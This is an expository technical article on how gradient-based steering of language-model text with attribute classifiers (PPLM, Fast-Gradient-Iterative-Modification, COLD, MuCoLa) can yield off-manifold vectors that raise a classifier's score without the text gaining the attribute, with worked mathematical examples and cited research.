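# Off-manifold adversarial inputs when steering text with attribute-classifier gradients

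## What does it mean to steer text with a classifier's gradient?

Steering text with a classifier's gradient controls what a language model writes without retraining it. A second trained model, the attribute classifier, estimates the probability that a text, or a vector representing it, has some attribute, such as positive sentiment, toxicity or a given topic. The classifier's output for the wanted attribute is its score. The gradient of this score with respect to the language model's internal vectors gives the direction in which to change them to raise the score, and the language model then continues from the changed vectors. The best-known version of the technique is PPLM, from *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), which used GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year.

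The gradient can push vectors to places where no real text would put them and where the classifier had no training examples. These vectors may score very high even though the resulting text lacks the attribute or makes no sense. Researchers call them off-manifold adversarial inputs.

### Tokens, vectors and gradients

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). An embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and adds information about its position. A stack of further layers then transforms these vectors. At every layer each position has a vector called a hidden state, or activation, which depends on the token there and on all the tokens before it. From the last hidden state the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those numbers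 into probabilities that sum to one. To write, the software draws a token from these next-token probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text x is the product of the steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Text is made of discrete tokens, but following a gradient requires a continuous space. Steering therefore has to act on vectors, either hidden states or soft tokens, which are continuous vectors used in place of words. Infinitely many vectors lie between the embeddings of "good" and "great", but usually none of them is the embedding of a word, so the method must eventually convert its result into real tokens.

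The gradient itself differs from the one that people usually associate with neural networks. In training, the data stay fixed and the gradient shows how to change the model's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the gradient shows how to change the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, drew this contrast for image classifiers, and their simplest case carries over to text. Suppose the score, taken as a logit (the number before conversion to a probability), is linear in a vector h:

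S(h) = w · h + b

The gradient with respect to h is then w for every h, and a step of size α along it raises the score by α‖w‖². For a deeper classifier, this formula holds only approximately and only near the current point, so a method has to recompute the gradient after each small step.

PPLM's sentiment classifier is close to the simple case. It is a single layer applied to an average of the language model's output vectors, with about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the language model. Because a linear score has no upper limit, moving far enough along w raises the logit above that of any existing review, whether or not any text has a vector there.

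### What the method aims at

The goal is to sample from p(x|a), the distribution of texts given that they have attribute a. An ordinary language model supplies only p(x). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The term p(a) is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect comparisons between texts. The remaining factors are the language model's p(x), which favours plausible text, and the classifier's p(a|x), which favours text with the attribute. Dathathri and colleagues took this scheme from image generation, where *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) had described the two factors as a "product of experts", each imposing a soft constraint.

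Three continuations of "The soup was", with invented numbers, show why both factors matter. A neutral one has probability 1 in 1,000 and a classifier score of 0.3. "Wonderful" has probability 1 in 2,000 and a score of 0.98, and "wonderful wonderful superb" has probability 1 in 10 million and a score of 0.9999. The garbled string has the highest score, but the product of probability and score is nearly five thousand times larger for "wonderful". The score is itself a probability and cannot exceed one, so no string can improve on 0.98 by more than about two per cent, while the language model's probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

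Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient becomes a sum too:

∇ log p(x|a) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(a|x)

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* gives each of these terms its own multiplier and uses a third to set the amount of random noise added at each step. The first term moves an image towards images in general, the second moves it towards a confident classification, and the noise keeps the results varied. Setting the multipliers to (0, 1, 0) leaves only the term that raises the classifier's score. Nguyen and colleagues used that setting to describe the earlier methods that had produced adversarial or fooling images.

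This derivation applies Bayes' rule to texts, but the gradient step changes vectors inside the language model. A language model assigns probabilities only to sequences of tokens, so a text has a probability p(x) but an altered hidden state does not. PPLM works around this by treating the classifier's factor as a function of the altered hidden states, with separate terms to keep the next-token probabilities near their original values. Bayes' rule therefore justifies the method's goal, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier's estimate means anything at the vectors the method produces along the way.

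### Two senses of "manifold"

To say that no real text would produce a given vector, we need a notion of where the vectors of real texts lie. The usual word for this region is "manifold", which the literature uses in two senses.

In the exact sense, the manifold is the set of vectors that texts actually produce, so a vector is either on it or off it. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, point out that a fixed vocabulary and a finite maximum length allow an astronomical but finite number of prompts. At any given layer, those prompts produce separate points, and in the paper's terms, the rest of the space is a hole. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, and found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six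 models. For embeddings, the exact set is much smaller and contains only the vocabulary vectors.

The other sense is statistical: the manifold is the dense region in and around which the vectors of ordinary text fall. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, state it as an assumption about a set M at a given layer. For inputs x that the model handles stably, with hidden state h(x),

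Pr[ d(h(x), M) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the hidden state lies within a small distance ε of M, except with a small probability δ. They also assume that the remaining layers decode a vector less reliably the farther it lies from M. Being off the manifold is now a matter of degree, and one can try to learn the region around M from data. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* by training diffusion models, which are commonly used to generate images, on a billion hidden states from Llama models.

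"Manifold" is a convenient name for the region where the vectors of real text lie, which should not be pictured as a smooth sheet. Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, assume that the region for text embeddings consists of several disconnected pieces. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens, in each of four language models, whose surroundings fail a statistical test for being a manifold in the mathematical sense.

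A hidden state can be outside the exact set but inside the dense region, or the reverse. Changing a hidden state by a millionth almost certainly moves it out of the exact set, but it stays deep in the dense region and the next token will probably be the same. A string of random tokens is a possible prompt, so its hidden states belong to the exact set by definition, though they may lie far from those of anything a person would write. Leaving the exact set is therefore nearly unavoidable and need not do any harm, so if distance from real text explains bad output, the relevant distance is from the dense region.

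### Adversarial and fooling inputs

The worry about such vectors came from computer vision. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified photograph that would give it a chosen label. The changes were hardly visible, yet they made a network label a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks classified as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. Gradient ascent on the pixels was one of the methods that worked. Their leading explanation was that a classifier learns only p(y|X), the probability of a label y given an image X, and so divides the entire space of images among its labels, including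 the large regions that contain no natural images. A model that also represented p(X) could lower its confidence in those regions.

Dathathri and colleagues expected the same of text. Citing the two image papers, they warn that PPLM, which can tune text to a classifier, will soon produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" if unchecked, as the text drifts into regions of low probability. Adversarial and fooling examples are different failures, and both have counterparts in text. An adversarial image still looks like the original and only its label has changed, whereas a fooling image doesn't look like anything recognizable.

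### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

An altered vector can score high on the classifier even though the text that the language model or decoder makes from it lacks the attribute. Fan, Li and Wei (2022) describe the clearest case in *Gradient-guided Unsupervised Text Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning*. Their system encodes a sentence as a vector, moves the vector along a classifier's gradient and decodes it. Sometimes the predicted label flips but the decoded sentence is identical to the original. They count this as an attack on the classifier, and it is the closest textual parallel to Szegedy's ostriches. Their method builds on that of Wang, Hua and Wan (2019), who had already related their own editing procedure to the generation of adversarial samples in *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*.

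A classifier can also misjudge the finished text, giving a high score to decoded words that a reader finds garbled or lacking the attribute. This can happen even when the input is made entirely of real tokens and so is on the manifold in the exact sense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction held, leaving only real tokens. A question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Human scores fell from about 81 on the full questions to 32 on the shortened ones, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer.

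Ratings in Fan and colleagues' comparison of older sentiment-transfer systems suggest the same thing. On restaurant reviews, a separate classifier found the target sentiment in 83.7% of one system's outputs and 85.9% of another's. Human raters, scoring a sample from 1 to 5 for the same sentiment, gave the systems 2.61 and 3.52. The lower-rated system used rules rather than gradients. It often kept the original complaint and inserted a cheerful phrase, which was evidently enough for the classifier to label the output positive.

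Steering can also succeed in adding the attribute but harm the text's fluency or content. In PPLM's sentiment experiment, with one sample drawn per prompt, altering GPT-2's hidden states raised the share of texts that human annotators judged to have the target sentiment from 19.3% to 39.6%. Rated fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, hardly changed (42.1 before, 41.8 after), so it did not reflect the drop in fluency that annotators reported.

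Work on current methods keeps finding that steering makes text worse. Most of it uses steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to hidden states, with no classifier gradient during generation. Xu and colleagues split the effect of steering into preference, the lean towards the wanted concept, and utility, the ability to produce a coherent answer to the prompt. In Gemma and Qwen models with 9 and 7 billion parameters, preference at first grew in proportion to the strength of steering and then levelled off, while utility was best near zero strength and declined from there. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) also reports that the steering effect saturates as strength increases, while perplexity and repetition get sharply worse. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model steered towards scientific testing methods stayed on topic but got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for".

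A false gain is a rise in the classifier's score without a matching rise of the attribute in the finished text. Only a gain lost in decoding and a misjudged text fit this definition. A clumsy but unmistakably positive review is a true gain, though a poor result. Sometimes it is hard to tell a true gain from a false one. When asked to make a complaint about rude service positive, Wang, Hua and Wan's system returned "always good with their always chop and knowledgeable oatmeal come always good customer". Someone who counts the approving words will call that positive and badly written, but someone who asks whether it praises anything may well say no and consider it a false gain.

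## How do the main methods turn the gradient into text?

A steering method changes vectors before it picks words. The classifier may therefore score vectors that are not yet text, and its score can rise without the final text showing more of the target attribute.

The methods differ in what they change and when they pick the words. PPLM changes the language model's stored record of the text so far and picks one word at a time. Fast-Gradient-Iterative-Modification changes a single vector representing a whole sentence. COLD and MuCoLa change every position in the text at once. All four date from 2019 to 2022, and the largest language model in their experiments was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters.

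### PPLM changes the cache

GPT-2 builds each hidden state partly from earlier positions, through an operation called attention. In every layer, it computes two vectors for each position, a key and a value. To process a later position, it compares that position with the earlier keys to set a weight for each earlier position, then adds up the values using those weights. Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, new tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software caches these vectors to avoid computing them again. In the version of GPT-2 that PPLM used, the cache holds about 49,000 numbers per token, because each of the 24 layers stores a 1,024-number key and a 1,024-number value.

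Dathathri and colleagues chose to alter the cache because earlier text influences later words only through it. The words already written stay the same, but the model's stored representation of them changes, which changes how it continues the text. The paper describes these changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

Before each new word, PPLM sets a change ΔH to zero and then repeats this update, usually 3 to 10 times:

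ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

Here H is the cache, α is the step size and p(a | …) is the classifier's probability for the wanted attribute. PPLM computes the length ‖g‖ separately for each layer, and a single step has length α‖g‖^(1−γ). With γ = 0, the step would be proportional to the gradient. With γ = 1, the setting for sentiment, every step has length α, however weak the gradient is. The sentiment experiments used α = 0.03 and ten steps per word, so each layer's cache could move by at most 0.3 per word.

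PPLM divides the gradient by its length, which matters most when the classifier already assigns the desired attribute a high probability p. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w, the gradient of log p is (1 − p)w, which shrinks fifty-fold as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The division cancels this shrinkage, so PPLM keeps taking full-sized steps when the classifier is almost certain. Before dividing, PPLM adds the gradient of a fluency term that pulls the next-word probabilities back towards their original values, so this term may determine much of the direction of those late steps.

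### A soft token stands in for the next word

To compute g, the classifier has to score a text that includes the next word, and that word doesn't exist yet. Sampling one would break the gradient, since a small change in the probabilities either leaves the sampled word as it was or swaps it for another. Standard workarounds exist. REINFORCE estimates the gradient from sampled words, and the Gumbel-softmax trick replaces the sample with a noisy mixture close to a single word. Dathathri and colleagues expected both to slow convergence. PPLM instead averages the embeddings e(v) of the whole vocabulary, weighted by the next-word probabilities p(v):

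ē = Σ p(v) · e(v)

The language model processes this soft token as if it were the next word, and the resulting hidden state goes into the average that the classifier takes as input. If taken to its limit, the optimisation would settle on the one word with the best score. Dathathri and colleagues wanted more varied text, so PPLM only shifts the probabilities and then samples from them.

The paper calls the averaged embedding "(a biased) estimate" of the next token's embedding. PPLM scores this averaged embedding, although the quantity of interest is the average score over the possible next words. The two values are guaranteed to match only if the computation from embedding to score is linear, and a language model is far from linear. As an invented example, suppose "superb" and "dreadful" are equally likely and would score 0.95 and 0.05. Their average score is 0.5, but the vector halfway between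 their embeddings could score 0.2 or 0.9, because no training text contained a word with that embedding.

In Uber's released program, *run_pplm.py* (2019), the classifier's input is an average of last-layer hidden states, one per position, although the notation p(a | H + ΔH) suggests that it is the altered cache. For a text of n tokens, n − 1 of these states come from an ordinary pass over the real text. The latest token's hidden state comes from a pass with the altered cache, but the program blocks the gradient there, so this state affects the score without guiding the update. The program computes one more hidden state from the soft token, using an unaltered cache. The gradient flows back only through the soft token, then through the next-word probabilities to the altered cache.

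This arrangement leaves less room for false gains than the notation suggests. An update can't push the averaged hidden states directly along the classifier's gradient, because nearly all of them belong to real text and stay fixed. It can raise the score only by changing which words are likely to come next. The remaining risk is that a mixture of words scores well when none of the likely words would. The soft token is also one of n + 1 vectors in the average, so its effect on the score shrinks as the text grows, though the normalisation keeps the steps at full length.

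Even the ordinary hidden states may differ from those the classifier was trained on. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on film-review sentences labelled with five grades of sentiment, but steering applies it to unfinished text on any subject. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step, may also treat the hidden states differently than it did in training. A to-do note in Uber's code, marked with Dathathri's first name, leaves this unresolved.

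### The altered cache carries over to the next word

After the last repeat, the language model runs once more with the altered cache and produces new next-word probabilities. PPLM blends these with the original probabilities, as a second way to keep the text fluent. It then samples a real token from the ten most likely candidates, and no later step revises that token.

ΔH starts from zero for every word, but Uber's program adds it to a cache that still contains all the earlier changes. The pass that gives the new probabilities also returns the altered cache, extended by the latest token it has processed, and the program uses this as the starting cache for the next word. The paper's equations also take the next cache from a pass over the altered one.

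For sentiment, PPLM updates the entire cache, so the keys and values of the prompt shift again with each word. At 0.3 per word, the total shift in a layer could reach at most 15 after fifty words, if every step pointed the same way, but in practice the steps will partly cancel. The ordinary pass starts again from the tokens each time, so PPLM keeps two representations of the same text. The classifier mostly scores the ordinary one, while the next word comes from the altered one, which can drift further from any real cache as the text gets longer.

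The carry-over also affects a remedy that Dathathri and colleagues used against repetition. In a topic experiment that used a word list instead of a trained classifier, large steps produced samples that ended in a long run of "science science science". Stopping the updates after twenty words led to much less repetition, and the text stayed on topic. The released program stops the updates by setting the step size to zero, which leaves the altered cache in place, so later words still depend on the earlier changes.

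### Step size and cost

The safe step size depends on the models. The main version of Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues' code uses a different classifier and a different copy of GPT-2 from the paper, and they warn in the repository's notes that its best settings differ from the paper's by a factor of roughly five. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied the same update to DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, and varied the step size and the number of repeats together. The replies lost fluency when both went past a certain threshold. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the right attribute was smaller for negative sentiment than for positive.

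Their sentiment classifier performed poorly even on real text. On film-review sentences held back from training, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 47 out of 100, compared with 78 on the training sentences and 55.5 for the best system they cite. Part of the low score is due to the difficulty of telling five grades of sentiment apart. Still, a gradient from such a classifier will sometimes point the wrong way even when the input vectors are on the manifold.

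PPLM is also slow. In the released program, each repeat takes two forward passes through the language model and one backward pass. With ten repeats, each token needs 22 forward passes, compared with one in ordinary generation. Madotto and colleagues measured 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics card. They then used PPLM's replies to train small add-on modules for DialoGPT. With these modules, DialoGPT took 0.123 seconds per token and needed no gradient during generation.

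### Editing a sentence vector until the classifier accepts it

Rewriting an existing sentence, such as turning a complaint into praise, allows a simpler design. In *Controllable Unsupervised Text Attribute Transfer via Editing Entangled Latent Representation*, Wang, Hua and Wan trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a sentence into a vector z and a decoder turns z back into the sentence. They separately trained a small classifier to recognise the attribute from z. The vector is "entangled" because training does not assign sentiment and content to different parts of it.

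To give a sentence a new attribute y′, the method looks for the nearest vector that the classifier C assigns to y′:

z′ = argmin ‖z* − z‖ subject to C(z*) = y′

Fast-Gradient-Iterative-Modification searches for this vector by gradient steps. If L is the classifier's loss, which is low when it predicts y′, one step is

z* ← z* − w · ∇L(C(z*), y′)

After each step, the algorithm multiplies the weight w by a fixed factor λ, smaller than one. It stops when the classifier's output is within a set distance of y′. If a run doesn't get that close, the algorithm returns to the original z and starts again with a larger weight. Wang, Hua and Wan introduced the restarts to avoid local optima, but the decaying weights are another reason to restart. For a starting weight w, the weights in a single run add up to at most w/(1 − λ), which is ten times w when λ = 0.9, so a run that starts with a small weight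 may never move z* across the classifier's boundary.

They took the step from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues' work on adversarial images. They write that they want a vector that differs more in the attribute, not "a tiny adversarial perturbation to fool the classifier", but their equations do not enforce this. Trying the weights from small to large favours small changes, and Szegedy and colleagues made their adversarial photographs by looking for the smallest change that produces a chosen label. The difference from the image work is that a decoder has to turn the edited vector into a sentence. The edit is more than an attack on the classifier only if it shows in the decoder's output, and no term in the search refers to that output.

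The construction of z also gives a simple test for some vectors that no sentence could produce. The encoder computes one vector per token, applies a sigmoid function so that every entry lies between 0 and 1, and adds the vectors up. The z of a sentence therefore never has negative entries, and for a sentence of nine tokens, about the average in the restaurant reviews that Wang, Hua and Wan used, every entry lies between 0 and 9. But the update rule doesn't keep the entries positive, and the classifier still returns a score when some are negative.

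The decoder writes the new sentence only after the classifier has accepted z′, and the algorithm never scores that sentence. If decoding loses the change, as sometimes happened in Fan and colleagues' related system, the algorithm still counts the edit as a success. Complete failures of this kind were probably uncommon on short reviews, since a different classifier, applied to the decoded text, found the target sentiment in 95.4% of the rewritten restaurant reviews. But that classifier was trained on the same reviews as the system, so it may have shared some of the first classifier's errors.

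### Changing every position at once

PPLM writes words in order without revising earlier ones, and its classifier has to score incomplete text. COLD and MuCoLa revise all positions together, so a requirement on the end of a text can affect its beginning. Both define an energy function, which is a sum of penalties for implausible text and for failing the user's requirements. They lower it using Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each gradient step. The noise makes different runs produce different texts and helps a run escape poor solutions.

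Qin, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *COLD Decoding*, gave every position a logit for each word in the vocabulary. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a text of twenty tokens becomes about a million numbers. If ỹ stands for all of them and E for the energy, one step is

ỹ ← ỹ − η · ∇E(ỹ) + noise

COLD starts from the logits the language model produces when it always picks the most likely next word. It runs for 2,000 steps with a step size η of 0.1, while the noise scale falls in stages from 1 to 0.01. At each step, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the language model takes a soft token as input at every position, which is an average of embeddings weighted by those probabilities. A temperature controls how close each average is to the embedding of a single word.

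COLD's experiments used no attribute classifier. The energy contained a fluency constraint, which compared the probabilities at each position with GPT-2's predictions from the soft tokens before it. A future-token constraint favoured text that made a given ending likely under the model, and an n-gram constraint favoured overlap with given words or phrases. Qin and colleagues combined these constraints to fill in the missing middle of a story, to revise an ending after a change in the plot, and to write sentences using required keywords.

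According to the COLD paper, any differentiable function that scores soft text can serve as a constraint, so a sentiment classifier could be added as one more term. That classifier would be more exposed to off-manifold inputs than PPLM's, because it would read a text made up entirely of soft tokens, while PPLM's reads one soft token among the hidden states of real words. The published experiments don't show how often this would lead to false gains. They do show that the language model faces the same difficulty, because it also scores fluency on soft tokens.

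COLD picks its words once, after the last step. It works from left to right, and at each position it takes the token with the highest logit in ỹ among those that are likely under the language model. With suitable noise and shrinking steps, Langevin dynamics should in theory eventually sample from the distribution that the energy defines, but that distribution is over soft sequences. If a position holds 60% "warm" and 40% "cold", the text may contain "warm", and the theory gives no guarantee about the energy of the finished sentence.

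### MuCoLa moves embeddings and sets a threshold

A full set of vocabulary logits for every position takes a lot of memory. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, observed that texts of more than 20 to 30 tokens become hard to fit on common graphics cards. Their method, MuCoLa, moves one embedding per position instead, which for GPT-2 Large means 1,280 numbers in place of about 50,000. For a sequence of embeddings e, the step is

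e ← Proj( e − η · ∇E(e) + √(2ηβ) · noise )

where β sets the strength of the noise and Proj replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. A run starts from randomly chosen tokens and lasts for at most 250 steps.

MuCoLa's experiments did use attribute classifiers, for positive sentiment and for avoiding toxic text. The usual way to include a classifier in an energy function is to give its penalty a fixed weight, which someone then has to tune against the language model's term. Kumar and colleagues have the user set a limit, for instance that the probability of toxicity f must stay below c = 0.1. With this one limit, the energy of a text y is

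E(y) = −log P(y) − λ · (c − f(y))

P is the language model's probability. The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how strongly the limit affects the text, and the method adjusts it at each step with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (f(y) − c))

Take α = 1 for simplicity. While the probability of toxicity is 0.6, λ grows by 0.5 per step. When the probability has fallen to 0.05, λ shrinks by 0.05 per step until it reaches zero, and from then on only the language model's term counts. (The actual algorithm damps these changes to keep them stable.)

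The threshold removes one cause of false gains. Once the text has met the limit for long enough, the classifier stops influencing the search, so nothing pushes the score on to 99.99%. PPLM has no such stopping point within its fixed number of repeats. Even with the threshold, a toxic text that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.05 meets the limit, just as a harmless one does.

The classifier and the language model must use the same embeddings for one step to serve both. Kumar and colleagues therefore retrained RoBERTa, a model often used for classifying text, with GPT-2 Large's embedding table. Because earlier work had found that ordinary classifiers can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, Kumar and colleagues also tried classifiers built from language models, each trained on texts of one class. Such a classifier has to assign a probability to every word of the text, which they hoped would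 make it more robust.

Kumar and colleagues added the projection after early runs without it mostly ended in garbled text. With the projection, the classifier scores only embeddings of real tokens, though these tokens need not form a real sentence. The space between embeddings still matters because the gradient describes how the energy changes very close to the current embedding, while the nearest other token lies some distance away. If a step ends closer to the old embedding than to any other, the projection restores the old token. A longer step uses the gradient at the current embedding to guess at a distant token, and the energy at the next step shows whether the guess was right.

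### Where the classifier reads something other than text

Whether a false gain can be detected during the search depends on when the method chooses words. PPLM and MuCoLa pass the chosen tokens to the classifier at the next step, so the next score drops if a gain disappears in the conversion. PPLM can also rank several finished samples by their scores. Fast-Gradient-Iterative-Modification converts its vector into words only at the end, and COLD does the same with its logits, so a loss at that stage is detected only if someone scores the finished text. In all four methods, the classifier may also misjudge real text, and scoring the chosen words does not protect against that.

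| Method | What it changes | What the classifier reads | When it picks real words | Where the classifier reads a vector that no text produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Cached keys and values in every layer | An average of last-layer hidden states, most of them from an ordinary pass over the text | One at a time, after 3 to 10 updates | At the soft token for the next word, and at the latest token, whose hidden state comes from the altered cache |
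| Fast-Gradient-Iterative-Modification | One vector for the whole sentence | That vector | All at once, after the classifier accepts the vector | At every step after the first change, including the vector it finally accepts |
| COLD | A logit for every vocabulary word at every position | Nothing in the published experiments, which had no attribute classifier; an added one would read soft tokens | All at once, after 2,000 steps | At every position and every step, if a user adds a classifier |
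| MuCoLa | One embedding per position | The embeddings after projection | At every step, by projection | Nowhere, though the tokens may form a string that nobody would write |

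## Why can the score rise when the attribute does not?

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its scores match the labels on a set of example texts. This constrains the scores at the vectors of those texts and, if the classifier generalises, at similar vectors. The classifier also scores every other vector in the space, but no training example corrected those scores.

Training the classifier more accurately would not help, because even the best possible classifier compares how probable a vector is under each class. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that those probabilities are zero or undefined outside the manifold, so the comparison is undefined there. A score of 0.99 at such a vector is neither right nor wrong, and using it as information about the text to come produces a false gain.

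### The gradient along and across the manifold

From a point on the manifold, some directions lead towards the vectors of other texts and the rest lead away from all texts. Any gradient is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part across it, at right angles to each other. Let T be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along the manifold, and let I be the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged. For a score S,

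∇S = T∇S + (I − T)∇S

By Pythagoras' theorem, the gain from a small step α∇S splits in the same way:

α‖∇S‖² = α‖T∇S‖² + α‖(I − T)∇S‖²

The share of the gain that comes from leaving the manifold is therefore ‖(I − T)∇S‖² / ‖∇S‖². Srinivas and colleagues use this ratio to measure how closely a classifier's gradient aligns with the manifold.

A classifier's accuracy constrains only the part of its gradient that lies along the data manifold. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, assuming that the data lie on a smooth manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For any classifier, there is another classifier that has the same output everywhere on the manifold but almost any gradient perpendicular to it. The two have the same accuracy on every test set, because the test examples lie on the manifold. Their gradients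 along the manifold also agree, because the slope along a surface depends only on the values on it.

In the simplest example from Anders and colleagues, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds another input, the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, the bank can add a thousand times this quantity to the logit without changing any decision. The weights on gender, income and tax are now 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000. Anders and colleagues were interested in how this hides discrimination from anyone who reads the gradient as an explanation. But someone who followed the gradient to find a higher-scoring applicant would also raise income while lowering tax, a combination that no real applicant could have.

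The construction also works on neural networks. Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers whose gradients, drawn as pictures, showed the number 42 for every input image. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent.

Text fits the theorem's assumption only loosely, because even the dense region of its vectors is probably not one smooth surface. We can still approximately separate the directions in which the hidden states of ordinary text vary a lot from those in which they hardly vary. If the variation is small but not zero, training still constrains the slope, but only weakly.

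### A worked example

Suppose a text's vector has three coordinates. The first is its content, the second is its attribute, and the third is zero for every text, so all texts lie in the plane (content, attribute, 0). A real text's attribute is −1 if the text is negative and +1 if it is positive. The classifier is linear with weights (0, 2, 6) and no constant term, so its logit is 2 × attribute + 6 × third coordinate. It gives every negative text a logit of −2 and every positive text a logit of 2, so it classifies every text correctly.

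Steering starts from the negative text (0, −1, 0) and takes one step of length 1 along the gradient. The gradient (0, 2, 6) has length √40, about 6.32, so the step is (0, 0.32, 0.95).

| Point | Coordinates | Logit | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | (0, −1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| After the step | (0, −0.68, 0.95) | 4.32 | 0.99 |
| Projected back onto the plane | (0, −0.68, 0) | −1.37 | 0.20 |
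| Nearest real text | (0, −1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |

After the step, the classifier is almost certain, but the nearest real text is still the one that steering started from. The third coordinate contributed 5.69 of the 6.32 that the logit gained, or 90 per cent, which matches the ratio above, 6² / (2² + 6²) = 36/40. Projection onto the plane removes this part and leaves a small real movement towards the positive texts. No real text has an attribute of −0.68, so choosing the nearest one undoes that movement too.

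A classifier with weights (0, 2, 0) would give every real text the same score as the first classifier, so no test on real texts could tell the two apart. Its gradient lies entirely within the plane. A step of length 1 along it would bring the attribute to 0 and the probability to 0.5. That probability is much lower than 0.99, but the attribute would move three times as far as it did in the step that reached 0.99.

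### Where the weights across the manifold come from

The theorem shows that misleading gradients are possible, and *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) explains why ordinary training doesn't avoid them. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is zero in every training example, the weight keeps the random value it had before training.

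Melamed and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and data in a flat subspace of a d-dimensional space. If ℓ of the d dimensions are off the subspace and k neurons are active for a given input, then with high probability the gradient across the subspace has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) )

With half the neurons active and nine-tenths of the dimensions off the subspace, this value is 0.47. When the dimensions off the subspace far outnumber the neurons, a change in those dimensions much smaller than the input reverses the network's answer, and the same change works for many inputs. In steering, a single meaningless direction would then raise the score of almost any text.

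The proof also suggests two partial remedies. If the random starting weights are smaller, less of them remains after training, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, shrinks any weight that the data don't support. In the worked example, this penalty would shrink the 6 towards zero without changing accuracy. The proof covers only flat subspaces and networks in which training changes just the first layer, but experiments by Melamed and colleagues suggest that the effects extend to deeper networks.

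Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give evidence from larger networks in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They trained versions of one image classifier with different penalties on the shape of its gradient. They made images by following each version's gradient towards a chosen class, and had a separately trained classifier label them. The ordinary version was 78.0% accurate on real photographs, and the separate classifier found the intended class in 59% of its images. A penalty designed to spoil the gradients lowered accuracy to 74.9% and the share of images labelled as intended to 16%. A penalty designed to improve the gradients lowered accuracy more, to 72.2%, but raised that share to 73%. A classifier's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to what its gradient would produce.

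### How small changes add up

The worked example needed a large weight of 6 because it had only one direction across the plane. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and small weights are then enough. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear score with n weights of average size m, and change every coordinate by at most ε. The most effective change moves each coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score then rises by

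ε · m · n

As n grows, the largest change to any single coordinate stays at ε, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. With 1,024 coordinates, an average weight of 0.5 and changes of 0.01, each coordinate adds only 0.005 to the logit, but together they add 5.1, enough to raise a probability of 0.12 to 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of n, so here it is about 32 times smaller.

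Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss. The error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because the classifiers work well on typical inputs but fail on unusual ones.

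PPLM spreads its changes just as thinly. For a text of twenty tokens, one layer's cache holds about 41,000 numbers, so the limit of 0.3 per word lets a typical number change by only about 0.0015.

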